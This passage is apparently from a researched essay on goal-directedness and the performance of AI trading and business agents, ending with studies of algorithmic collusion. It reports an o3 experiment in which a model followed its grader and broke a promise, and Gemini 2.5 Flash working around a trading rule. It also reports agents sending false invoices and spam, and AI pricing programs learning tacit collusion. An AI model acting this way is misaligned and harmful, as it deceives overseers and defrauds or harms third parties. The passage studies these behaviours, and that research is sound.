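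Whether the rule counts as an agent depends on how the observer describes it. If volatility doubles and the program re-estimates σ, its quotes appear to adapt, although the rule that turns σ into quotes stays the same. Kenton and colleagues' method requires the observer to sort variables into those that describe a particular situation and those that describe how the world works, and volatility could reasonably go in either group. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing settles how to sort the variables, so the same system can pass or fail the test for agency.

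The goal behind the rule is at least easy to inspect. Hummingbot's *Guide to the Avellaneda Stoikov Strategy* explains that users of the trading program can set γ, the market maker's level of caution, by hand or let the software calculate it. When a user sets γ, it is a number in a settings file.

### A trained market maker, and whose goal it has

A designer who uses reinforcement learning doesn't write the quoting rule, so the system's goal can differ from the designer's. In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues trained programs to make markets in a simulator built from eight months of order-book data for ten stocks. At each step the program chose one of nine pairs of quotes or cleared its inventory with an immediate trade. The natural reward was profit, meaning the money earned on trades relative to the mid-price plus the gain or loss on inventory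 when the mid-price moved. Programs trained on profit often held large inventories, in effect betting on the direction of the price, and their results were unstable.

The researchers got steadier results by rewarding a deliberately inaccurate measure of profit, which discounted gains on inventory by a fraction η but counted losses in full. With η = 0.6, a program holding 100 shares was credited with only $4 of its $10 gain when the price rose by $0.10, but with the full $10 loss when the price fell by the same amount. In tests on HSBC shares, programs began to switch to small, neutral inventories at an η of about 0.1. At 0.6, their average result turned from a loss into a profit, and the standard deviation of their daily results fell by more than 90%. Average profit fell on several other shares. Discounting gains and losses equally made the original problems worse.

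This market maker has at least three candidate goals. The researchers wanted steady profits, the training process maximised the discounted measure, and the finished policy might be best described as keeping its inventory near zero. Kenton and colleagues would usually count the training process as the agent, and not the finished policy, because the policy no longer adapts. If an exchange began paying market makers to hold inventory, retraining would produce a different policy, but the existing one would still keep its inventory small. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats the same way, since a thermostat wouldn't adapt to a heater that cooled the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater.

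The score of MacDermott and colleagues applies to the finished program, regardless of how its behaviour arose. A principal should measure the program itself to predict what it will do next week, but needs to know what the training process rewards to predict what next month's retrained version will do.

### The agent with $1 million

The language model behind the $1 million agent may also stay fixed during trading, but the agent can respond to new information in its instructions or data, so it is much easier to test than Spooner and colleagues' programs. After arbitrage losses, the ETH pool earns more than the dollar pool at 80% volatility but less at 100%. If the agent switches pools accordingly, it is responding to what its deposit would earn.

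The principal can then check whether the agent pursues the return as an end or as a means. The principal could simulate a run in which the agent's choice of pool never affected the account's value. An agent whose only goals were the return and the drawdown cap would stop responding to volatility. If it still left the ETH pool when volatility rose, it would seem to be avoiding volatile pools for some other reason.

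A trading system can sensibly be said to pursue a goal if we can predict its actions well by assuming that it seeks some outcome, and if its actions would change when different actions led to that outcome. The constant-product pool and the random traders fail the second requirement. The inventory rule meets it only for changes in variables that its formula includes, such as volatility. Spooner and colleagues' finished programs mostly fail it, although the process that trained them meets it. The principal has to test whether the language-model agent meets both requirements.

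### Ability and effort

An agent can score badly because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't good at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent's result with the best result its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

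Suppose random allocation between the pools would return 1%, and an agent's skill at estimating volatility, tested separately, is good enough to earn 4%. If the agent earns 3%, it scores (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or about 0.67. A less skilled agent that earns 3%, the most it could, scores 1.

The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on stacking simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate one block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall a tower it could build with estimates that accurate.

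Most models performed below their abilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its abilities.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the test measures a real property of each model. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The test also measures only the pursuit of the goal given in the prompt. A model whose training favoured short answers might stop measuring early because it was pursuing brevity. For the same reason, a trading agent might check volatility only once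 before moving $1 million.

Later work has tested how easily a model gets distracted from its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. An advertised fee might similarly distract a trading agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another test, by Chiappetta and Mahari, based on American case law about intent. Part of it grades how well a system keeps to a goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it.

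### Why trades alone can't identify a goal

All of these measures start from a goal or a set of candidate goals. A sceptic can argue that behaviour never establishes which candidate is right:

1. The evidence is a record of what the system did in the situations it met.
2. A goal predicts an action only in combination with beliefs and abilities.
3. For any record, many combinations of goals, beliefs and abilities predict every action in it.
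4. Some of these combinations predict different actions in situations outside the record.
5. The record therefore establishes neither the system's goal nor what it will do in those situations.

The second premise is a particular problem for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. An observer who knows what a dog wants can infer from its actions what it believes about unattended food. An observer of a language model is often unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. If a trading agent stays in a liquidity pool that is losing money, it may want something other than a return, or it may have underestimated volatility.

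The third premise is true in a trivial way, since a utility function that rewards exactly the trades in the record will always fit them. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over outcomes and leaving out the system's own actions, and they suggest penalising complicated functions as an alternative. But neither remedy separates goals that are all simple. Suppose that the dollar pool always pays 3%, and that the agent may put its money in only one pool at a time:

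| Goal | ETH pool pays 12%, volatility 80% | ETH pool pays 12%, volatility 100% | ETH pool pays 2%, volatility 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest advertised fee | ETH pool | ETH pool | Dollar pool |
| Highest return after arbitrage losses | ETH pool | Dollar pool | Dollar pool |
| Most exposure to ETH | ETH pool | ETH pool | ETH pool |

A year of data from the first column would fit all three goals perfectly, but one week from each of the other columns would be enough to distinguish the goals, assuming the agent knew the rates and the volatility.

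The fourth premise makes the argument important in practice. If two goals led to the same trades in every market the agent could face, the principal would have no reason to care which goal the agent was pursuing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* allows that in such cases there may be no fact of the matter. The goals in the table lead to different trades in a volatile market, when mistaking one for another would be expensive.

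Past behaviour can still help predict what an agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an internal model of the world guides the agent, and derives bounds on what it might do in new environments. These bounds limit what anyone can predict from behavioural data alone, but they also rule out some actions.

### Narrowing the candidates

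The usual response is to create informative situations instead of waiting for them. Arghal and colleagues cite a result that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter designs the environments. The result also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, always maximises its utility and generalises perfectly, and they doubt that these assumptions hold for language models. A trading agent's choices in simulated markets can still rule out candidate goals. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes simulations in which an adversary profits from a market maker's losses or displaces its quotes, and similar simulations could create conditions that are rare in historical data.

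Simulations have trouble detecting the goal of doing well by whatever standard someone is checking, because an agent with this goal behaves perfectly in any test it recognises. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) avoided this problem by changing what a model believed. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from synthetic documents that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

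For a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is strong evidence that the later version was following the grader on this task. Its behaviour could not have shown this while following the grader and following the leadership appeared to require the same actions. A principal could use the same method to test whether a trading agent respects its drawdown cap only because it believes someone is monitoring the account. The method requires retraining copies of the model, and it tests only the rival goals the experimenter has thought of.

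A model's internal activity can help reveal what it believes. Arghal and colleagues trained simple programs to read this activity in the maze model, and recovered a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal. Its moves were broadly consistent with that map. If someone could read a trading agent's estimate of volatility in the same way, they could tell whether the agent had misjudged the market or was pursuing a different goal.

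Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for goals inside a language model as it wrote programs in several steps. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carry information about the next step. Three tokens before the model began writing a step, a description decoded from these heads matched what it went on to do more than 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the signal into the model while it was writing in a different programming language, it carried out the same step in up to 96% of cases. However, the model could still largely do the next step with the 122 heads disabled, so other parts must carry the information too.

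The researchers propose that the model keeps re-reading its goal from the instructions instead of storing it as it works. By changing what its attention heads read partway through a step, they could make the model switch to a different goal. If trading agents work the same way, anyone who can edit the mandate in an agent's instructions can change its goal during a task.

These experiments found the next step but not the final aim. Reading "move the deposit to the dollar pool" inside an agent would leave the same possible goals as watching it move the deposit. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that neither behaviour nor internal evidence can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too pessimistic for a principal who only needs to distinguish between a few specific goals. Choosing between the three goals in the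 table takes two well-designed tests, and the o3 experiment separated two goals that had looked identical. Internal evidence is harder to get because a principal whose agent uses a model over the internet usually can't inspect the model's activations.

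## How language-model agents perform with money

Since late 2025, several groups have given language-model agents real or simulated money to trade with, and most of the agents lost some of it. Wang (2026) notes in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that thousands of agents already trade with their users' money. Large financial firms are more cautious. Business Standard reported in May 2026 that JPMorgan Chase, the hedge fund Balyasny and others use language models for nearly everything except trading, where they still require a person to be involved.

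### Contests in live markets

The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on a crypto exchange. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a cryptocurrency's price without owning it, and could use leverage to place bets larger than the money behind them. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received prices, trading volumes and the state of its account every two or three minutes, but no news. It replied with an order or a decision to hold, and its only stated goal was to maximise profit.

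One trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much could depend on a single decision. On 19 October, the model bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,026, a $67,000 position in an account worth about $10,300. It then chose to hold 443 times in a row, until bitcoin reached the model's target price of $111,000 almost 16 hours later. Bitcoin had risen by 2.8%, but the trade earned about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. If bitcoin had fallen by 1.5%, to the price at which the model planned to sell, the account would have lost about 10%.

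Qwen3-Max gained $2,232 over the season and paid $1,654 in fees, about 17% of its starting capital. DeepSeek v3.1 gained $489. The other four models lost heavily, though reports differ on how much. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the losses between $3,081 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $6,267 for GPT-5. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives balances that work out to losses of $4,201 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $5,874 for GPT-5.

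Later that autumn, Nof1 ran four two-week contests in US technology stocks. Eight models received $10,000 for each contest. One contest called for defensive trading, another for high leverage, and a third let the models see how their rivals were doing. According to Business Standard, six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, announced on 5 December 2025 that Grok 4.20 had made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average, as ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports. The other seven models therefore made a profit in only two of their 28 results.

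In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong's business school began a longer test of ten models. Each model started with $100,000 and traded currencies, precious metals and the S&P index for six weeks at live prices. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports returns from 9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen down to −15.1% for DeepSeek. The announcement credits Qwen with the strongest return in two places and Kimi K2.5 in another. Qwen seems more likely to have won, because the announcement gives its return but not Kimi's. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether the $100,000 was real or simulated.

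### How much luck can explain

Luck could easily have produced Qwen's 22% gain in the first season. A price with a volatility of 60% a year has a standard deviation of 60% × √(2/52), or about 12%, over two weeks. If six traders with no skill each held an independent investment with that volatility, the luckiest would finish 15% ahead on average. At five times leverage, the standard deviation rises to about 59%.

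Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, compared the models with a simulated program that traded the same cryptocurrencies at random, with similar leverage and frequency. By 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the better of the two. This is little evidence of skill because six models were competing, and the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do so well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Both models lost most of their gains in the following week.

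Even a much longer contest may be too short to detect an agent's advantage. If an agent's true advantage is m a year and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of s, its average return will typically take (2s/m)² years to reach two standard errors above zero. At a volatility of 60%, detecting an advantage of 20% a year would take 36 years. The agent with $1 million in two liquidity pools would need even longer. At 80% volatility, the ETH pool earns one percentage point a year more than the dollar pool after arbitrage losses, but the value of a deposit there swings by about 40% a year with the price of ETH. Detecting that advantage from account balances would take 6,400 years, unless the principal first subtracted the effect of ETH's price.

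Repeated runs of the same model measure luck more directly. In Wang's stock-market simulations, two runs that differed only in the random seed (the number that sets a model's random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 market was 8.7 points. A ranking based on one run per model would therefore partly reflect differences in seeds.

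The rankings have changed from contest to contest. DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena's first season and last in Hong Kong. Grok was among the big losers in the first season, then won the stock contests a month later. The model versions and markets differed, so each developer's models may have improved or suited one market better. But Qwen's two good results are not enough reason to trust it with savings.

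Luck explains the losses less well. Traders with no skill and no costs would make a profit about half the time, but only six of the 32 results were profitable. But the results aren't independent, because the models traded the same kind of shares over the same short period, and one bad fortnight could have hurt most of them. Trading costs are a more general explanation. In early trial runs, Nof1 found that its models traded too often and took small gains that the fees wiped out, so it rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 such contests. Business Standard reports that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. The contests are therefore better evidence that a typical agent loses money than that any particular agent is best.

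### Market exposure and remembered prices

A share portfolio, like a deposit in the ETH pool, can gain just because the market rises. Analysts find what an agent's choices added by subtracting the gains due to beta, the portfolio's sensitivity to the market, and the gains from favouring a style, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners. The remainder is alpha, the part of the return that could reflect skill in choosing investments.

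*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026, with the companies' identities hidden. Klement reports in *AI cannot pick stocks* that Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%, against 36.9% for the main index, but the paper attributes none of that lead to stock selection. Nine of the ten models had negative alpha. The exception, Claude Opus 4.7, returned 51.8% on average, of which 35.0 points came from the market, 16.6 from style and 0.2 from stock selection.

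Wang found much the same in the United States. Six models made weekly decisions about 56 large stocks in simulations of three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. Wang also replaced each stock an agent chose with a random one from the same industry on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent. The models were small to mid-size, so the study doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

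Backtests, which simulate trading on past prices, are useful because researchers can repeat them. But a language model may have read about the period during training. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no market data and asked it how particular stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. A backtest of the model on those periods would partly measure its memory.

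Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, used 598 company earnings announcements to test whether such memories turn into profits. Given only a company's stock symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly said whether the shares rose or fell relative to the market for 59.2% of announcements made before its training data ended and 53.3% of later ones. An agent based on Google's Gemini earned 0.326% per announcement before its cutoff when it could see the company's name, but lost 0.255% per announcement afterwards, so a principal who saw only the earlier result would have wrongly expected a profit.

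Mistimed news can also inflate backtest results. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. is paired with that day's 4:00 p.m. closing price. In his benchmark study, Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% per trade when it could act only after a headline was published.

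Researchers can reduce these problems by hiding names and dates, and by separately reporting results from before and after a model's training cutoff. Live contests avoid them completely, because no model can have seen future prices. But each trading day happens only once, so a live contest can't be repeated enough times to separate skill from luck.

### A season of football betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, April 2026) studied the problem in sports betting, which offers many similar decisions with clear outcomes. Five models bet on a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds. Each model had decades of match data and could write its own prediction software. It had to place at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays, though a penny was enough. The aim was to make the bankroll, the money available for betting, grow as fast as possible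 over the long run.

The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly formula, which sets the size of a bet. Suppose a winning bet earns r for each pound staked, and the bettor wins with probability p. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of the bankroll, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + rf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these multiples:

p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

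Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the stake that maximises growth:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

For example, a bettor with £100,000 who expects to win an even-money bet (r = 1) 55% of the time should stake £10,000, because the formula gives 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If the 55% is right, staking 10% of the current balance on each of 120 such bets will typically turn £100,000 into about £182,000. If the true chance is 50%, five percentage points lower, the same strategy will typically leave about £55,000.

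Many professionals therefore stake only part of what the formula recommends. With a quarter of the Kelly stake, the typical result in this example is a gain of 30% if the estimate is right and a loss of 4% if the chance is really 50%.

Every model lost money on average over its five runs, as Grady and colleagues report:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
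| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

The main reason was poor prediction. On the bets they placed, all five models gave less accurate probabilities than the bookmakers' odds did. The odds also included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, which a bettor must overcome to profit.

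Bad staking made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly formula in its reasoning, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent used neither the formula nor any other principled way of setting stakes. In seven runs, which may overlap with those nine, the agent wrote code for the formula but never used that code when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function that staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, then repeatedly failed to format its commands correctly and accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. That implies a bankroll of about £116,000, so the agent was ahead when it made the mistake.

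The models were also slow to learn from new results. In one run, GLM-5 found that it had no top-division data for Luton, a newly promoted team, and stopped betting on its matches, but it kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had also just been promoted. Runs in which the agent kept updating its approach lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those in which it never did. Model strength may explain part of that gap, because the stronger models adapted more often.

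Here too, the agents might have remembered the scores. GPT-5.4 recalled in its reasoning that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but it followed its statistical model anyway, as instructed. The agents' poor results suggest that they made little use of remembered scores. All five models are older than the ones that ran businesses in Andon Labs' December 2026 test.

### Running a business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in commercial settings, gave three recent models the broader task of running real businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses had bank accounts and websites, could take payments, and ran for 77 hours from 30 November (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The average loss per business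 was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, but its advertising cost more than those sales brought in. One of its businesses, which printed funeral programmes on the day of the order, made two sales and lost $503, the most of any business in the test. A model that spent nothing would have come first. The 77-hour test was too short to tell whether early advertising would have paid off.

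Agents have done better with simulated customers than with real ones. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average in Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business. The two tasks differ in length and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the simulation inflates a model's results, but it suggests caution in using simulated profits to predict real ones.

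### Whether better tools and data would help

Several people close to these contests think the agents lose because they lack good tools and information. Azhang told Business Standard that language models need sophisticated supporting software and data "to even give them a chance". In Alpha Arena's first season, the models had no news, no memory of their earlier decisions and no way to run code. Moran expects the same agents to do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. As of May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web and take several steps before trading.

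Intelligent Alpha, a firm that runs a fund using language models, gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts and web searches. In the last quarter of 2025, the best model correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. Such forecasts may not lead to trading profits, because share prices may already reflect the same information.

More direct tests have been less encouraging. Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a research report and more than 30 papers on sports prediction. In separate runs, they also moved it to Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running the model as an agent. Its average final bankroll fell in both cases, though with only three runs of each, the decline may be noise. Wang added information about competitors, short selling (bets that a price will fall) and company insiders' trades to what an agent saw about upcoming earnings, and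 split its reasoning into stages. Neither change made much difference. In Wang's other experiments, two models earned as much without news headlines as with them.

Specific expert advice looks more promising. Grady and colleagues asked specialists from leading betting funds to help write a 52-point guide for scoring strategies, including how they treat promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with only 26.5% of the points. In three further runs, the researchers showed it the guide, and its returns improved even though it didn't follow all the advice. This suggests the model could carry out better methods than it chose by itself.

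Poor public results also can't rule out profitable private agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no trading bot with a lasting advantage, but he expects anyone who builds one to keep it quiet. This is a reasonable guess about incentives, but secrecy isn't evidence that a seller's agent is profitable.

### Losing money while pursuing it

An agent can lose money even when it is pursuing profit, because it may lack the ability to do better. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness helps to distinguish a lack of ability from a failure to pursue the goal by comparing an agent's result with the best its own abilities allow. In KellyBench, an agent that can't predict matches better than the bookmakers does best by betting a penny each matchday. Over the season, it would lose at most about 0.5% of its bankroll, which was £220 before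 the researchers rescaled it to £100,000. By this standard, weak forecasting alone doesn't explain a loss of half the bankroll, because the agent also failed to notice its weakness or to act on it.

One GPT-5.4 run came close to this. After a series of disappointing results, the agent concluded that it had no advantage over the market and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. It pursued its goal fairly well, even though it was bad at predicting football. Kimi K2.5 accidentally bet £114,000 after writing the right formula but failing to operate the tools, so that bet isn't evidence of a strange goal or a lack of effort.

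Agents can pursue profit aggressively and still earn nothing. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. But almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time. The same instruction produced both reckless effort and very little effort, so a principal cannot predict from the instruction or the final balance how hard an agent will try.

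Following a rule is a separate ability. In a trial version of Alpha Arena, Nof1 barred models from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning included complaints about the limit, and the model issued a new trading plan to get around it, then went back to holding. Wang got better compliance by instructing an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of the account in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. In all six pairs of runs, the agent held a smaller share in stocks with the instruction than without it, by 30.3 percentage points on average. Its largest drawdown was 9.4 points smaller. The principal with $1 million in two pools therefore has more reason to expect an agent to follow a clear rule about when to leave the ETH pool than to find the better pool unaided. But Wang's agent had little reason to resist the cash rule, and these runs don't show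 how it would treat a rule that kept it from making a large profit.

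## Collusion, deception and herding that no one programmed

An agent told only to earn a return may keep prices unfair for other traders, mislead its principal or join a wave of selling. The remedy depends on whether the agent's goal or a simpler mechanism explains this conduct. If the conduct serves the goal, the principal can discourage it by changing the objective, but that may not correct a habit left over from training or an error that the agent shares with thousands of other agents.

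### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Two shops selling similar goods earn more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. A cartel discourages undercutting by threatening that if one member cuts its price, the others will cut theirs until the cheat has lost more than it gained. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high this way without communicating.

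Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs can learn to collude without being programmed to. Two programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each action in each situation. Each program could choose among 15 prices, so its table had 3,375 entries, one for each price it could set after each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices. The programs started by trying prices at random and gradually settled on those with the highest estimates. They ended up charging more than competing firms would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

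*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) repeated the forced cut with programs of this kind. The rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much, and the program that cut first lost money. A good explanation is that each program holds its price because cutting would lose money, given how the other responds. Neither needs a goal of colluding.

### Two routes to collusion among traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the question to a securities market. In each period their programs trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period. Two informed traders know what the asset will pay. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the combined order of the informed and noise traders, but not who sent what, and raises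 the price as that order grows.

In this market, informed traders collude by trading less. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual and every 1,000 shares bought raise its price by $1. If both traders buy 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8, and each earns $4 a share, or $16,000. Neither can do better by changing its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. If both buy only 3,000, each earns $18,000. But a trader who buys 4,500 while the other buys 3,000 makes $20,250 and leaves the other with $13,500. Cheating gains $2,250, and each later period of competitive trading earns the cheat $2,000 less than colluding would, so it takes two periods of this punishment to deter cheating.

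Dou and colleagues used Q-learning programs to make the informed traders' decisions. Each program chose among 15 order sizes based on the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, so its table of estimates had 46,500 entries. After every trade, it updated one entry by giving 99% weight to the old estimate and 1% to the sum of the profit just earned and 0.95 times the best estimate for the next situation. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times.

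The programs learned to punish when there was little random trading and many investors who responded only to price. Under those conditions, the last price reveals how heavily the informed traders bought. At first, large orders have the highest estimated profit because the rival is still choosing at random. As the random choices die out, both programs place large orders, profits fall, and the estimates for large orders drop. Eventually, small orders have the higher estimate after a moderate price move. Both programs then trade lightly, which keeps the next price move moderate, so the pattern repeats. After a big price move, large orders still have the higher estimate, so a trader who breaks the pattern sets off heavy trading by both.

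These programs earned about 10% more than competing traders would, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could make. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period, both programs traded heavily in the next period and lost money as a result. The programs did not react to tiny price shocks, but their reactions to medium and large ones were similar in size, as expected if any shock above a threshold triggers the same response. In the most convincing test, the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, and the extra profit fell to zero.

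With a lot of random trading, the programs still traded less than competitors would, but for a different reason. Suppose random buying pushes the price up by a further $20. That costs a trader $80,000 on an order for 4,000 shares and $60,000 on one for 3,000. The program lowers its estimate of the order size it used and stops choosing it, so it never gets the later results that would show the loss was bad luck. Random selling makes the estimate too high, but the program then keeps choosing that order size, and further results correct the estimate. Unlucky losses are biggest on large orders, so the programs abandon those too readily. Both programs make this error, so both profit from it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

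Forcing one program to deviate distinguishes the two mechanisms, because in the noisy market the other program didn't react. In their own trading market, Tran and Yu found that a Q-learning trader could gain 23% of a period's competitive profit by breaking such a pattern. A competent profit-seeker would break it. The learning error therefore predicts the trades better than the goal of profit does, even though the programs were trained only on profit.

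The punishment result may be the less robust of the two. Tran and Yu saw only a weak reaction to a deviation in a quiet version of their market, and deviating was still profitable. They don't mention investors who respond only to price in describing the market, and Dou and colleagues find that punishment can't be sustained without enough of these investors.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the study's abstract denies any agreement or intent. Economists do distinguish high prices backed by a threat from "spurious collusion", a term that *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) traces to Calvano and colleagues. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, both mechanisms hurt other traders by making the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

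### Slow learning, identical programs and simple markets

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million periods to settle, which is about 114 years at one price change an hour. The trading programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which is eight months to nearly 1,600 years at one trade a second. Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds already train such programs in simulated markets before using them.

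Faster algorithms also weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a newer method that learns about neighbouring prices from each result, instead of updating one entry at a time. It could reach high prices backed by punishment within 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly prices. But only 36% of the tested deviations were unprofitable, and profits averaged about 30% of the way from competition to monopoly, which raises doubts about how reliably the method colludes.

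Some collusion should also fade over time. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that Q-learning programs with no memory of past prices return to competition if they explore enough, though this can take extremely long if they weight future profits heavily. Changing how programs learn is a more practical way to fix the learning error. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a proof that collusion disappears if programs update their estimates for all actions at once, including those they didn't take. Tran and Yu confirm that this kind of update removes the error in trading, and a firm might adopt it just to earn more.

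Most of these experiments have a program compete against a copy of itself in a market with steady demand and no new entrants. The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns German petrol stations. As Frick recounts, margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had all adopted pricing software, and didn't change significantly when only one had. This partly answers the objection that the experimental markets are too simple, and suggests that adoption by one firm isn't enough to raise margins. Theory doesn't settle what happens when the programs differ, and *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that unequal pricing technology can even increase collusion.

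### Language models as sellers and traders

Language models avoid the long training because they arrive knowing a good deal about markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits Fish and colleagues with the first experiments on collusion among language-model sellers, which found prices above the competitive level. Researchers have since varied who is in the market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and set their patience by instructing them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods:

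| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
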